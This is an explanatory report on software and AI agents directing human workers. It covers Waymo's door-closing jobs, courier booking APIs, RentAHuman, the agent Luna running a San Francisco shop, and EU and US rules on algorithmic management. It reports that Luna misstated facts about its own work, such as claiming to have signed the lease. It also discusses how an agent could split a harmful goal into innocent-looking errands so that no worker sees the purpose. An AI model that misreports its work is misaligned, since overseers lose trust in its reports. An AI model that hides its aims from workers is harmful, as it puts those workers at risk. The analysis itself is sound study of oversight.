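One car got help without using a platform. Don Adkins was walking along the Sunset Strip in Los Angeles when a synthetic voice from a stopped Waymo asked for someone to close its right rear door. The door looked closed, so Adkins was going to ignore the request, but a driver stuck behind the car started honking and he pushed the door shut. Nobody paid or employed him. This is a charming example of software getting a stranger to do physical work, but not a very strong one, because the request was obviously harmless and Adkins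 seems to have acted largely because of the honking.

The Atlanta work appears to have continued beyond the pilot. The Next Web (2026) reported that by 19 March 2026 it was part of DoorDash Tasks, through which businesses pay couriers for short jobs other than ordinary deliveries. *Put 8 million Dashers to work for your business*, DoorDash's undated page advertising Tasks ("Dashers" are its couriers), lists closing doors on stranded robotaxis among the jobs available. DoorDash therefore probably still offers door closing, but the page doesn't establish that couriers in Atlanta still do it.

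Waymo may not need them for much longer, because its newer van, built by the Chinese company Zeekr, has sliding doors that close automatically. By August 2026 all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles could use these vans, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). Atlanta was not on the list, and Waymo has tested a Hyundai model whose doors don't close automatically.

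### Did the car hire the courier?

It would be useful to know whether the car's software or an employee requested the courier. If the software did, it hired a person to do physical work the car needed, and the courier was the only person who made a decision about that job. If an employee did, the case is closer to a garage phoning for a tow truck.

The published accounts don't settle this. DoorDash told WSB-TV (2026) that Waymo would alert a driver in the area, which could describe either arrangement, and the joint statement is no clearer.

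Waymo has people who could make the request. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. If one ride in a thousand ended with an open door, that would be about 400 doors a week, or 57 a day, which 70 people could easily handle by hand. So Waymo wouldn't have needed to automate the requests, although doing so would have been fairly simple, because the car already detects the open door and has its location.

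The courier sees the same offer either way. People at the two companies made the agreement, chose the task and decided to pay for it, even if no one approved each order individually.

### How a business books a courier by program

Ordinary businesses already send couriers on errands without anyone typing the order into DoorDash or Uber. They use a programming interface, or API, which lets one program send orders to another. Uber's delivery service for businesses is Uber Direct, and DoorDash's is DoorDash Drive.

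Uber's *Overview* describes how a shop uses Uber Direct. A customer enters an address in the shop's app, and the shop's program requests a price from Uber. If the customer accepts the price and completes the order, the program sends Uber the delivery details. Uber then offers the job to a courier, who accepts it in the same app that drivers use. Uber sends updates to the shop's program as the courier collects and delivers the goods.

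Uber's *Get Started* includes an example of a delivery across Manhattan that costs $5.58. The estimate is 18 minutes until pickup and 44 minutes until delivery, and the price is good for 15 minutes. The order contains a name, address and phone number for each end of the trip, and describes one item, a box for a mobile phone.

DoorDash Drive orders are similar. The table combines the fields in DoorDash's *Drive API (2.1.2)* with the stricter rules for live deliveries in the company's *Integration requirements*.

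| Information in the order | Required for a live delivery? |
| --- | --- |
| Pickup address and phone number | Yes, or the code of a store that DoorDash has on file |
| Drop-off address and phone number | Yes |
| Recipient's first name | Yes |
| List of items | Only for businesses that deliver restricted goods, such as alcohol |
| Value of the goods | No |
| Written instructions for the courier | No |
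| Reason for the delivery | There is no field for this |

The business can also ask for a photo, a signature or an identity check at the door. It receives the courier's first name, location and type of car. The courier gets an address, a contact number and perhaps a note such as "enter through side door", and so may know less about the business than it knows about the courier.

A courier delivering someone's dinner doesn't need to know why they wanted it, and most customers would object to explaining. A platform therefore has to rely on other ways of keeping bad orders out.

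To use Uber Direct, a business needs an account, which it can open by itself only in some regions. It has to accept two sets of terms and provide a valid credit card. Until Uber approves the account for live deliveries, the business can send only test orders, which no courier receives. Uber says access may also require its written approval.

DoorDash checks more before it gives a business access. Its staff review the finished software and watch a live demonstration of a test delivery. The business has to agree to DoorDash's terms, obey the law wherever it operates, and have safeguards against sending forbidden goods, including illegal drugs, weapons and explosives. To send alcohol, it needs a licence to sell it and a separate agreement with DoorDash. If a business breaks the rules, DoorDash can disable the credentials its program uses to place orders. DoorDash is currently restricting access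 to live deliveries, and advises developers who haven't finished their software to pause.

These checks mostly cover who the business is and what it sends. They give DoorDash someone to hold responsible and a way to cut that business off. But they happen mainly before the first delivery, and after that DoorDash depends largely on the business to police its own orders.

### When the customer's program is an AI agent

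Unlike a shop's ordering program, which follows fixed steps, an AI agent could decide that it needs a courier. DoorDash now advertises Tasks for this purpose. According to DoorDash's *Real-World Task Dispatch*, an agent can take a user's request, find the address, choose an item and book a courier, with "No human in the loop".

That phrase overstates it a little, since a person makes the original request and another person delivers the item. Only the people in between, who would have placed the order or found a courier, are no longer involved. Their absence still matters because they were the ones who could notice an odd order.

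The suggested errands include delivering gifts, restocking a small business from a list of approved suppliers and photographing storm damage for insurers. Couriers can also move documents, keys, prototypes or anything else that fits in a bag. This menu restricts errands far less than DiDi's, which lists only one task.

DoorDash also checks the courier's location and sends the customer's program a timestamped proof of completion. An agent directing a series of errands could use these reports to identify a failed step and order it again, which makes multi-step plans more practical. However, a photo of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't prove that the right person received it.

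The service is small so far. When DoorDash (2026) announced Tasks, it reported more than 2 million tasks since 2024, less than a fifth of the number of orders it now delivers in a single day. That total includes jobs like photographing restaurant dishes, and doesn't show how many of the tasks came from AI agents. Tasks was then available only in parts of the United States, excluding California, Colorado, New York City and Seattle.

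DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said in Turin on 7 October 2026 that a growing number of AI agents would increase demand for physical delivery networks and human labour (Constantin, 2026, *DoorDash’s Tony Xu says AI agents will increase demand for human labour*). He reasoned that agents are useful for tasks people repeat, and that many of those tasks have a physical part, such as shopping, eating, or picking up and returning things.

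I think the first half of this is more convincing than the second. Agents that shop will certainly place delivery orders, but many of these will replace orders people would have placed themselves, which creates no extra work for couriers. Demand rises only if agents make errands so easy that people order more of them, which seems plausible for returns and other chores people put off. Even then, robots could do some of the work, and DoorDash is building one. Xu also has a reason to be optimistic, because his company would profit from being the delivery network for AI agents.

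### The killing of Loletha Hall

In the other case, Loletha Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver from Columbus, Ohio, went to William Brock's home in Clark County on 25 March 2024 to collect a package. She thought it was an ordinary delivery job. The case involved no AI agent or business account.

Scammers had been phoning Brock that morning. They claimed that a relative was in jail, according to WOWO's *Scam Call Led to Fatal Ohio Uber Driver Shooting*, and the calls turned into threats. According to My Columbus Magic's *Ohio Man Convicted in Fatal Uber Shooting of Black Woman*, they demanded $12,000 in supposed bond money and threatened his family, and one of them sent Hall to the house through the Uber app. Hall was unarmed and knew nothing about the calls. Brock assumed she was part of the scheme and shot her six times.

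Brock admitted killing Hall but testified at his trial that he had believed his life was in danger, and his lawyer argued self-defence. The jury rejected this in about an hour, WHIO-TV reported, and on 14 January 2026 found him guilty of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. On 2 February the judge sentenced Brock, by then 83, to 21 years to life in prison, according to Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026).

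Law&Crime, drawing on court records, describes both Brock and Hall as victims of the same scammers, though that doesn't excuse Brock. The scammers had brought two strangers together at a door, and neither knew what the other had been told.

The prosecutor, Daniel Driscoll, said the case was one of many involving financial scams. It is unclear what Uber or the police have done since to prevent errands like this one, or whether anyone has identified the callers.

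This is hard for a platform to prevent, because collecting a package from a house is an ordinary job. The threats were made in phone calls outside the app. A ban on weapons or drugs would not have helped, nor would a better prediction of whether Hall would accept the job. Checks on the customer's account might have helped, but someone with bad intentions can pass every check.

A warning to the other people involved might do more than a list of banned goods, because it would address what went wrong more directly. If Uber had messaged Brock before Hall arrived to say that a customer had booked a driver who knew nothing about the reason for the pickup, he might have hesitated. The warning might still have failed, because Brock was frightened and had no particular reason to trust a message about a stranger coming to his house.

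### What workers know, and who is responsible

Couriers can complete a job without knowing who wants it or why. The couriers in Atlanta knew more than most, because the offer named Waymo and they could see the open door when they arrived, but they couldn't tell whether a person or a program had requested them. Hall had only an address and a package to collect, and she presumably trusted the errand because it came through Uber like any other.

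This bears on the argument that a hostile AI would need a company, or some substitute for one, to get people to work for it. The scammers had no drivers or dispatch software, but they got a worker to Brock's door by placing an order with a company that had both. For a single errand, then, access to a customer account can be enough to substitute for a company.

I wouldn't generalize far from this case. The scammers were people, and they requested one routine task. That doesn't show that outsiders could direct hundreds of drivers for months without the platform noticing, since a long campaign would leave many more payments and complaints to investigate. Hall was willing to collect a package, not to take part in extortion. The scammers got her to the house by making the errand look like ordinary work, and she might well have refused if she had known about the calls.

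The two cases differ most in who was accountable. Waymo is a known company with a contract, so DoorDash can bill it or end the arrangement. A courier injured on a door job has a company to complain about and perhaps to sue. After the San Francisco power cut, a member of the city's governing board called for a hearing into Waymo's operations. In Ohio, a court could punish the man who fired the gun, but his trial did not establish who had placed the order.

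Orders from AI agents could resemble either case. If a business gives an agent access to its DoorDash account, the business is still the customer, and DoorDash can hold it responsible for what the agent orders. Holding the business responsible is less effective if the agent orders things the business never wanted, since the business may not find out until the bill arrives. On marketplaces built for AI agents, such as RentAHuman, workers may find it even harder to learn who is behind a request.

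## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman is a website where an AI agent can post a task, choose a person to do it and pay them. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026 after a day and a half of AI-assisted coding, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). DoorDash's programming interface mostly lets a business send a courier from one address to another, whereas RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, invites customers to "post anything".

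There is little evidence that much work gets done through RentAHuman, even though it sounds like the clearest case yet of software directing people. A small shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent has hired and managed staff, is probably better evidence.

### How an agent hires someone

An agent connects through the site's API or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to outside tools. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's guide for agents. The agent can open its own account with just a name and an email address, or link itself to a person's account with a code. It then describes the task and sets the pay and the number of workers, from 1 to 500. The guide's examples include paying someone $35 to collect a package from a post office and paying ten people $75 each to hold signs in Times Square for two hours.

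People apply, and the agent can message them and choose among them. It can also search the profiles and approach someone directly. The site holds the payment in escrow until the work is done. The worker sends proof, often a photo, and the agent or its owner checks it and releases the money. If neither acts, the site pays the worker automatically. In the guide's example, this happens two days after the deadline.

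A person usually still has to supply the money. An agent that hires someone through a standard account receives a link to a card payment page, and for some bookings, according to the guide, the agent's human operator pays. But API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* also lists wallet spending controls and payment in stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency with a steady value. An agent with a funded wallet could probably decide to hire someone, book them and pay them without any human approval along the way.

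Uber's software handles only a few kinds of task. It chooses the driver, and the phone's location shows whether the trip took place. On RentAHuman, the poster describes the task in free text, chooses the worker and judges the result. An AI agent that posts a task therefore has far more freedom than dispatch software, and more ways to make mistakes. It might, for example, accept an old photo as proof or refuse to pay for good work.

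### Many profiles, few finished tasks

The homepage listed more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026 but did not show how many tasks had been completed. Profiles are free to create, and many of the early ones may not have represented anyone looking for work. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. In February, one of the newspaper's sources, the researcher Christopher Helm, found that the site had left its data unprotected. He downloaded 500,000 profiles, of which more than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

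Artificial Studio sells AI tools and ends the story with an advertisement for them, so the story isn't an ideal source for Die Zeit's findings. The zero may also leave out some work, because the site handles direct bookings and publicly posted tasks separately, and the "Total Bookings" column might count only direct bookings.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) provide the best independent count in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. They downloaded every publicly listed task on 20 February and found 303. The homepage gave a total of 12,049, but that matches the number of places for workers. A task that asks 500 people to follow a social media account, for example, has 500 places. In March, Becher reports 11,300 "active bounties" for 590,000 workers, or about 50 workers per bounty. These bounties are probably places too, and if so, the site had much less work to offer than that ratio suggests.

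Posters had marked 37 of the 303 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone being hired. The posters may have got what they wanted from applicants without paying, or they may have closed tasks they no longer needed. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Escrow doesn't help in such cases because it protects only workers the poster has formally hired.

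The paper's figures are inconsistent, but they imply that workers had filled between 100 and 300 of the 12,049 places. Becher reports Tani's claim that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs by March. That is possible, since eleven tasks with 500 places each would be enough to reach that number, but it would be a very steep rise in three weeks unless the February listings omitted most of the finished work.

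Liteplo claims the company reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, according to Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*. That doesn't show that workers are completing tasks, because the site sells them verified accounts for $9.99 a month, and about 2,000 subscriptions could have produced all of that revenue. Helm contacted hundreds of users, including some who had paid for verification, and none had ever received a job.

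It is even harder to tell how many tasks came from AI agents. Of the 303 tasks, 99 arrived through the API or MCP, and the rest through the ordinary website. But a person can send a task through the API, and a program can operate a web browser. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that software submitted them, though a person may have come up with them. Workers had no good way to find out, because the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 sent through the API or MCP.

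A few tasks did look like what the founders had promised. An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell and explained, "I need a body". Mehta and Deshkumar can't rule out that people, not AI agents, wrote these posts. They found only 14 tasks that required someone to be in a particular place, apparently out of the 168 still open, so most of the work could be done remotely.

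WIRED's Reece Rogers tried to find work on RentAHuman in its first two weeks. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him even at $5 an hour, so he began applying for tasks. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting point while Rogers was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing, and every task was advertising for AI start-ups.

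Nobody outside the company seems to know how many tasks people have completed and been paid for, or how many of those tasks an agent chose by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar made their count when the site was less than three weeks old, and there seems to be no comparable count since. The homepage now also advertises user testing, design comparisons and sign campaigns, which ordinary businesses might buy without using an agent.

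### Weak rules and willing applicants

Neither the homepage nor the guide for agents lists forbidden tasks, though the site's terms may. Each agent has a cryptographic key that stops others from impersonating it. The key doesn't reveal who controls the agent, and one user can create several identities. If a poster disputes the quality of the work, the site freezes the payment until an administrator decides.

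The site restricts users by country. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer describes signing up and learning that paid tasks were not available in Iran.

Mehta and Deshkumar found requests for fake accounts, impersonation and other kinds of fraud, and concluded that the site lacked even basic screening. They wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging posts that moved the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, 51 of them correctly. This probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 tasks, and a dishonest poster could easily change the wording. The paper's breakdown by type of abuse adds up to only 35 tasks, so 51 may be too high. Still, the site could clearly have blocked the crudest requests.

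The applications on RentAHuman are weak evidence that some people would follow an improper instruction, which the experiments at Alibaba and elsewhere couldn't show. One post offering $60, which both researchers classed as an attempt to get around an account's security, received 79 applications. Some applicants may not have understood the request or may have been bots, and there is no sign that anyone carried it out.

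As at Uber, the chance that someone accepts a task depends on how many people see it. The typical task had 695 views. If only one viewer in 200 were willing to do it, and each view came from a different person deciding independently, the chance of at least one applicant would be 1 − 0.995^695, or about 97%. So even if nearly everyone refuses a bad request, someone in a large open marketplace may still accept it.

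Screening posts one at a time also misses harm spread across several of them. The JURIST commentary warns that an agent could divide a harmful goal into errands that each look innocent, so that no worker sees the purpose. To spot this, the site would have to compare tasks from the same poster, and perhaps from several accounts.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna has a company card, a phone number, email and internet access, and it monitors employees through the shop's security cameras, according to RetailWire. The shop, Andon Market, sells things like books, candles, chocolate and sweatshirts.

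| Decision | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a shop | | Had the idea and set the goal and budget |
| Premises | | Signed a three-year lease |
| Type of shop, stock and prices | Chose them | |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and hired two full-time workers | Employ them legally and guarantee their pay |
| Dismissing an employee | Recommended it | Asked for the review, gave guidance, approved it and carried it out |

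Unlike dispatch software, Luna fits the definition of an autonomous agent fairly well. According to Andon Labs' blog, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company handed over the space for Luna to "do whatever it wanted with it". Luna advertised for staff because the shop needed them. Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired, was wary of AI recruitment scams and told reporters he was "a little jarred" by the interview, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs also runs a café, where the lead agent screened applicants for a barista's job, interviewed them by phone and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports.

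Luna also made some odd mistakes. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that it told a journalist the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan when using a contractor website's list of countries. A human manager could make that last mistake, but would probably notice it before the painter was due.

These errors are a reason to be careful with Luna's own account of its work. In *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days in, the agent reports growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. By August the store appeared to be doing worse. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes significant losses to the agent's decisions. The entry gives no figure, and a new gift shop with a three-year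 lease could easily lose money under a human manager too.

The same entry describes the first known case of an AI manager dismissing a worker, for repeated lateness, but this makes Luna sound more independent than it was. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs asked Luna to compare the employee's attendance with the shop's policies. Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company. People then checked the legal and ethical issues and carried out the dismissal. At Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, it was disputed whether anyone had to approve a dismissal, but in Luna's case someone did, and may also have influenced the recommendation.

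The shop shows that an agent can recruit people and give them work over several months, at least when a company signs the lease and guarantees wages. It is much less clear how well the agent manages them. Andon Labs has an interest in showing what AI can do, the shop has only two employees, and nobody appears to have measured how often they follow Luna's instructions.

### Whether the site matters

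Many critics think RentAHuman is mainly a publicity stunt. Futurism reports that holding signs in public became the site's usual job, and one worker in Tokyo held a poster announcing that an AI had hired him to hold it. Artificial Studio calls the operation a scheme to raise the value of the web address, citing a post in which Liteplo said it could be "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". One boast is weak evidence for that, and the site was still running ten months after its launch.

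Others object to how the site treats workers. The JURIST commentary argues that "renting" people revives an old idea that labour law had largely displaced, and Becher reports complaints of dehumanisation. The founders reply that an AI boss won't shout or play office politics. Alibaba's pickers did rate software as fairer than a person, but they were already being paid, and Rogers's ten messages in a day suggest that an AI can be an annoying boss too. If the site has as little work as the February data suggest, it can't be exploiting many people through their jobs. It can still take up users' time and charge some of them $9.99 a month for a better chance at the few jobs available.

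AI agents could keep hiring people even if RentAHuman closed. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* says the site is probably a joke, but one that highlights a real gap in what AI can do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents able to hire people bring the risks of AI into the physical world, and notes that they could also hire people through established freelance sites such as Upwork. Johnson, whom Luna hired, told NBC News that he found the job on Indeed, an ordinary recruitment site.

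## Laws that put people back in charge of the software

When the AI agent Luna recommended dismissing a shop worker, Andon Labs chose to have people make the final decision. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, will require delivery and ride-hailing platforms to have a person make any decision to block a worker's account, though software may still assign jobs, set pay and monitor workers.

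A directive tells governments what their national laws must achieve, but it doesn't bind companies by itself. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put those laws in place. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft the day before the deadline. Couriers in most of the EU therefore can't yet rely on the rules described below.

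### What platforms have to disclose

By a worker's first day, the platform must tell the worker in writing which automated systems it uses to monitor workers and make decisions about them. It must explain the main factors behind those decisions, their relative importance and how the worker's behaviour affects the result. It must also give the grounds for blocking an account or refusing to pay.

An answer like that could have helped the British Uber driver who wondered whether the offers had stopped because of two refusals. A company could easily explain a formula that its engineers wrote by hand, but a model like GenMatch, which learns its own weights, would be harder to explain. The directive makes no exception for such software.

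Disclosure could also help the platforms, since the drivers in Wang and Fielbaum's simulation declined far fewer offers when they could read the rules.

The directive bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data about them when they aren't working or offering to work. Platforms also may not use personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a right such as taking collective action. A European platform could therefore legally predict that a courier will turn down a €4 order, but probably not that the courier will join a boycott of €4 orders, even though the same history of refusals might predict both.

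A ban on prediction wouldn't prevent every penalty for striking, because software can penalise workers after a strike without having predicted it. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike.

How much protection a worker gets depends partly on whether they count as an employee.

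| Protection | Employees | Self-employed workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure and limits on data | Yes | Yes |
| A person decides on blocking an account | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review of decisions | Yes | Yes, except those who count as business users under a separate EU law |
| Safety duties | Yes | No |

The directive makes it easier for workers to claim employee status. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

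### A courier blocked at two in the morning

Suppose a courier marks three orders as delivered while apparently several streets from the customers, and the platform's software gives the courier a high fraud score as a result. The courier may have stolen the food, or the phone may have recorded the wrong location.

Under the directive, the platform may use the score to alert someone, but a person must decide whether to block the account. This applies even to temporary blocks, because the rule covers restricting and suspending accounts as well as closing them. There is no exception for nights, so the platform must either have someone on duty or leave the account open until morning, by which time a dishonest courier might have taken several more orders. That risk is probably the best argument for automatic blocks.

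If an employee reviews the case and suspends the account that night, the platform must send the courier written reasons without undue delay, and by the end of Tuesday. The courier can also ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority for the job.

If the courier requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a specific written reply. A message that only repeats "fraudulent activity" would not be specific enough.

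If the review finds that the phone was at fault and the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks of the original decision, or pay compensation if it can't. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, which could mean changing the software or no longer using it. But the deadlines don't align, so a courier who waits ten days to request a review may get the reply ten days after the correction was due.

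The directive doesn't require the platform to reopen the account during the review. A full-time courier could lose two weeks' income even if the platform meets every deadline. It isn't clear that an honest mistake by the platform would count as an infringement that entitles the courier to compensation.

If the courier goes to court, the judge can order the platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential information about the software. The platform is not allowed to punish the courier for complaining.

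### Why Uber's reviewers didn't count

Before the directive existed, courts already had to consider what a human decision involves. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary describes a case at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in which Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without any personal contact. The drivers wanted to know what data Uber had used and how it had reached its decisions.

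Uber replied that staff on a specialist team examined signs of fraud, and that at least two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. On 4 April 2023 the court rejected this defence and found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant information. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications its reviewers had or how they had influenced the outcome, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Approval by two people wasn't enough without evidence that either had assessed the decision. The court also ruled that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

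Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### Can a person just approve whatever the software recommends?

One objection to the directive is that a tired employee could click "approve" on every fraud alert. The platform could then claim that a person had made each decision, and couriers would be no better off.

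The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the training and authority to override the systems. The law must protect staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so. These requirements are close to Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for useful human approval, but the directive contains little about how much time staff should have for each decision. An employee who handles 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to phone the courier.

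The requirements on training and authority apply to the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems and to the contact person who explains decisions, but the article on blocking accounts requires only "a human being". A platform could argue that any employee qualifies, though courts will probably expect more, as the Amsterdam court did under the GDPR.

A reviewer who approved every deactivation could do a lot of damage. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. People who had lost their accounts for good may have been harder to reach, so the true share of mistaken deactivations could be lower.

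Reviewers might rarely overrule the software because it is accurate or because they aren't checking its decisions, so counting how often they overrule it isn't a good test of their review. A platform could check whether they are reviewing carefully by secretly giving them 50 cases in which the software recommends suspending a courier the platform knows did nothing wrong. If the reviewers suspend 48 of those couriers, their approval is very little evidence that a suspension is justified. The directive doesn't require such a test, but it would fit well into the evaluations platforms must carry out.

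### Safety, and what a two-yearly evaluation can miss

At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect the people who work through them, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, they have to change the system or, if appropriate, stop using it.

Dispatch software can change a lot in two years. Meituan reportedly cut its longest time limit for a three-kilometre delivery by more than a third in that time, and a European platform could do the same between one two-yearly evaluation and the next. The platform would have to tell workers before introducing a change that affected their working conditions, but managers might not think of it as a change if a model tightened the limits by learning from faster trips.

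The safety duties are better suited to this problem. Platforms must assess whether their software increases the risk of accidents, stress or strain injuries, and take preventive measures. They may not use it in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. A deadline that riders can meet only by running red lights would surely break that rule. It is less clear how a court would treat a deadline that most riders can meet safely by skipping their breaks.

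These duties protect only workers in an employment relationship, although self-employed riders face the same dangers on the road. Eurofound reports that in January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected blanket employee status for Uber drivers. The new presumption of employment may help some of them, but others could remain outside the safety rules.

### An €825 million fine, six years later

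A company that breaks the directive's rules on data, disclosure and human decisions can be fined up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of the safety duties.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under the GDPR for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud, and persistently low ratings could get drivers permanently removed from the platform. The authority found that Uber had neither informed drivers properly nor provided adequate human review.

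The Dutch regulator's $966 million fine against Uber is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says it will appeal. A fine that size gives other platforms a good reason to hire human reviewers, but it came late for the drivers, whose complaint reached the French regulator in 2020 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The fine doesn't compensate them for lost income.

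Regulators also have to know that something has gone wrong. A courier whose account stops working will notice immediately, but one who gets slightly fewer good offers each week may blame a quiet month and never use the right to an explanation. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions in online marketplaces clearly enough to challenge them.

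The European Commission can sue governments that missed the deadline. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a whistleblower directive late. Such fines put pressure on governments, but a courier in Berlin still has to wait for a German law or rely on the GDPR.

### Quotas in American warehouses

The directive applies to platforms that organise work at a customer's request, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary warehouse employee whose scanner sets the pace. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that no EU law covers every kind of algorithmic management in conventional jobs. They want the Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act to guarantee independent human review in those jobs too.

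Some American states have instead regulated the quotas. California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and the penalty for missing it. Workers who think a quota has kept them from taking breaks or made them work unsafely can request data on their own work speed for the past 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

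AB 701 sets no cap on the rate, but it bars employers from requiring a quota that would make workers miss meal or rest breaks, avoid the toilet or break safety rules. Employers must also allow reasonable time for walking to the toilet. If the quota is 300 items an hour and a worker makes a ten-minute trip, the employer could comply by expecting 250 items for that hour, so that the worker doesn't have to speed up afterwards.

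In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands, written notice of their quotas. The fine was $100 for each of 59,017 violations. Amazon appealed, saying it doesn't have fixed quotas. The status of the appeal is unclear.

The dispute matters more than the money, which is a small sum for Amazon. Because Amazon compares workers with each other every week, it can't tell a picker on Monday what speed will be enough to avoid a warning on Friday. If such a ranking isn't a quota, employers could avoid the law by replacing a fixed target with a moving one, and workers would know even less about what they had to do. The Commissioner believed the law was meant to prevent exactly this kind of comparison.

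Under AB 701, the Commissioner must also consider an investigation when an employer or site has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the warehouse industry's average. Amazon's national rate in 2023 was a little over 1.3 times the average, so the company as a whole wouldn't meet that threshold, though individual warehouses might. Unlike the EU directive, AB 701 doesn't require a person to make the decision to dismiss a worker.

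### A global treaty and the missing employer

In June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual meeting of governments, employers and unions, adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention. It is the first global treaty on platform work, but it binds only countries that ratify it. Those countries must bring their laws into line with it and report to the ILO, which can't fine a platform. For now the treaty has little direct effect on what an app can do to a driver. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify it because it would set a minimum standard worldwide.

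All of these laws rely on a company or employer that regulators can find. The EU directive places its duties on the platform even if another firm runs the software. A customer who books a courier has none of those duties, and a court can't fine or question the software that calculates a fraud score.

It can be hard to establish who employs a worker, even on a well-known platform. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses subcontracting in German food delivery and supports a proposal to require platforms to employ riders directly. The directive is weaker. It requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection as other workers and, where appropriate, to make the platform and the subcontractor jointly liable.

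Some couriers rent another person's account because they have no right to work or are too young. If the platform blocks that account, it sends the reasons to the registered owner. The courier who was renting it may never see them, and may be afraid to ask for a review.

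## Limits on dispatch software and limits on an autonomous agent

DoorDash's dispatch software chooses a courier after a customer places an order. It never decides what is needed, such as a weather station for a neighbourhood. The software works the same way if the customer is an AI agent. The agent then decides what to order, as a person otherwise would, and the design of the dispatch software doesn't restrict that decision.

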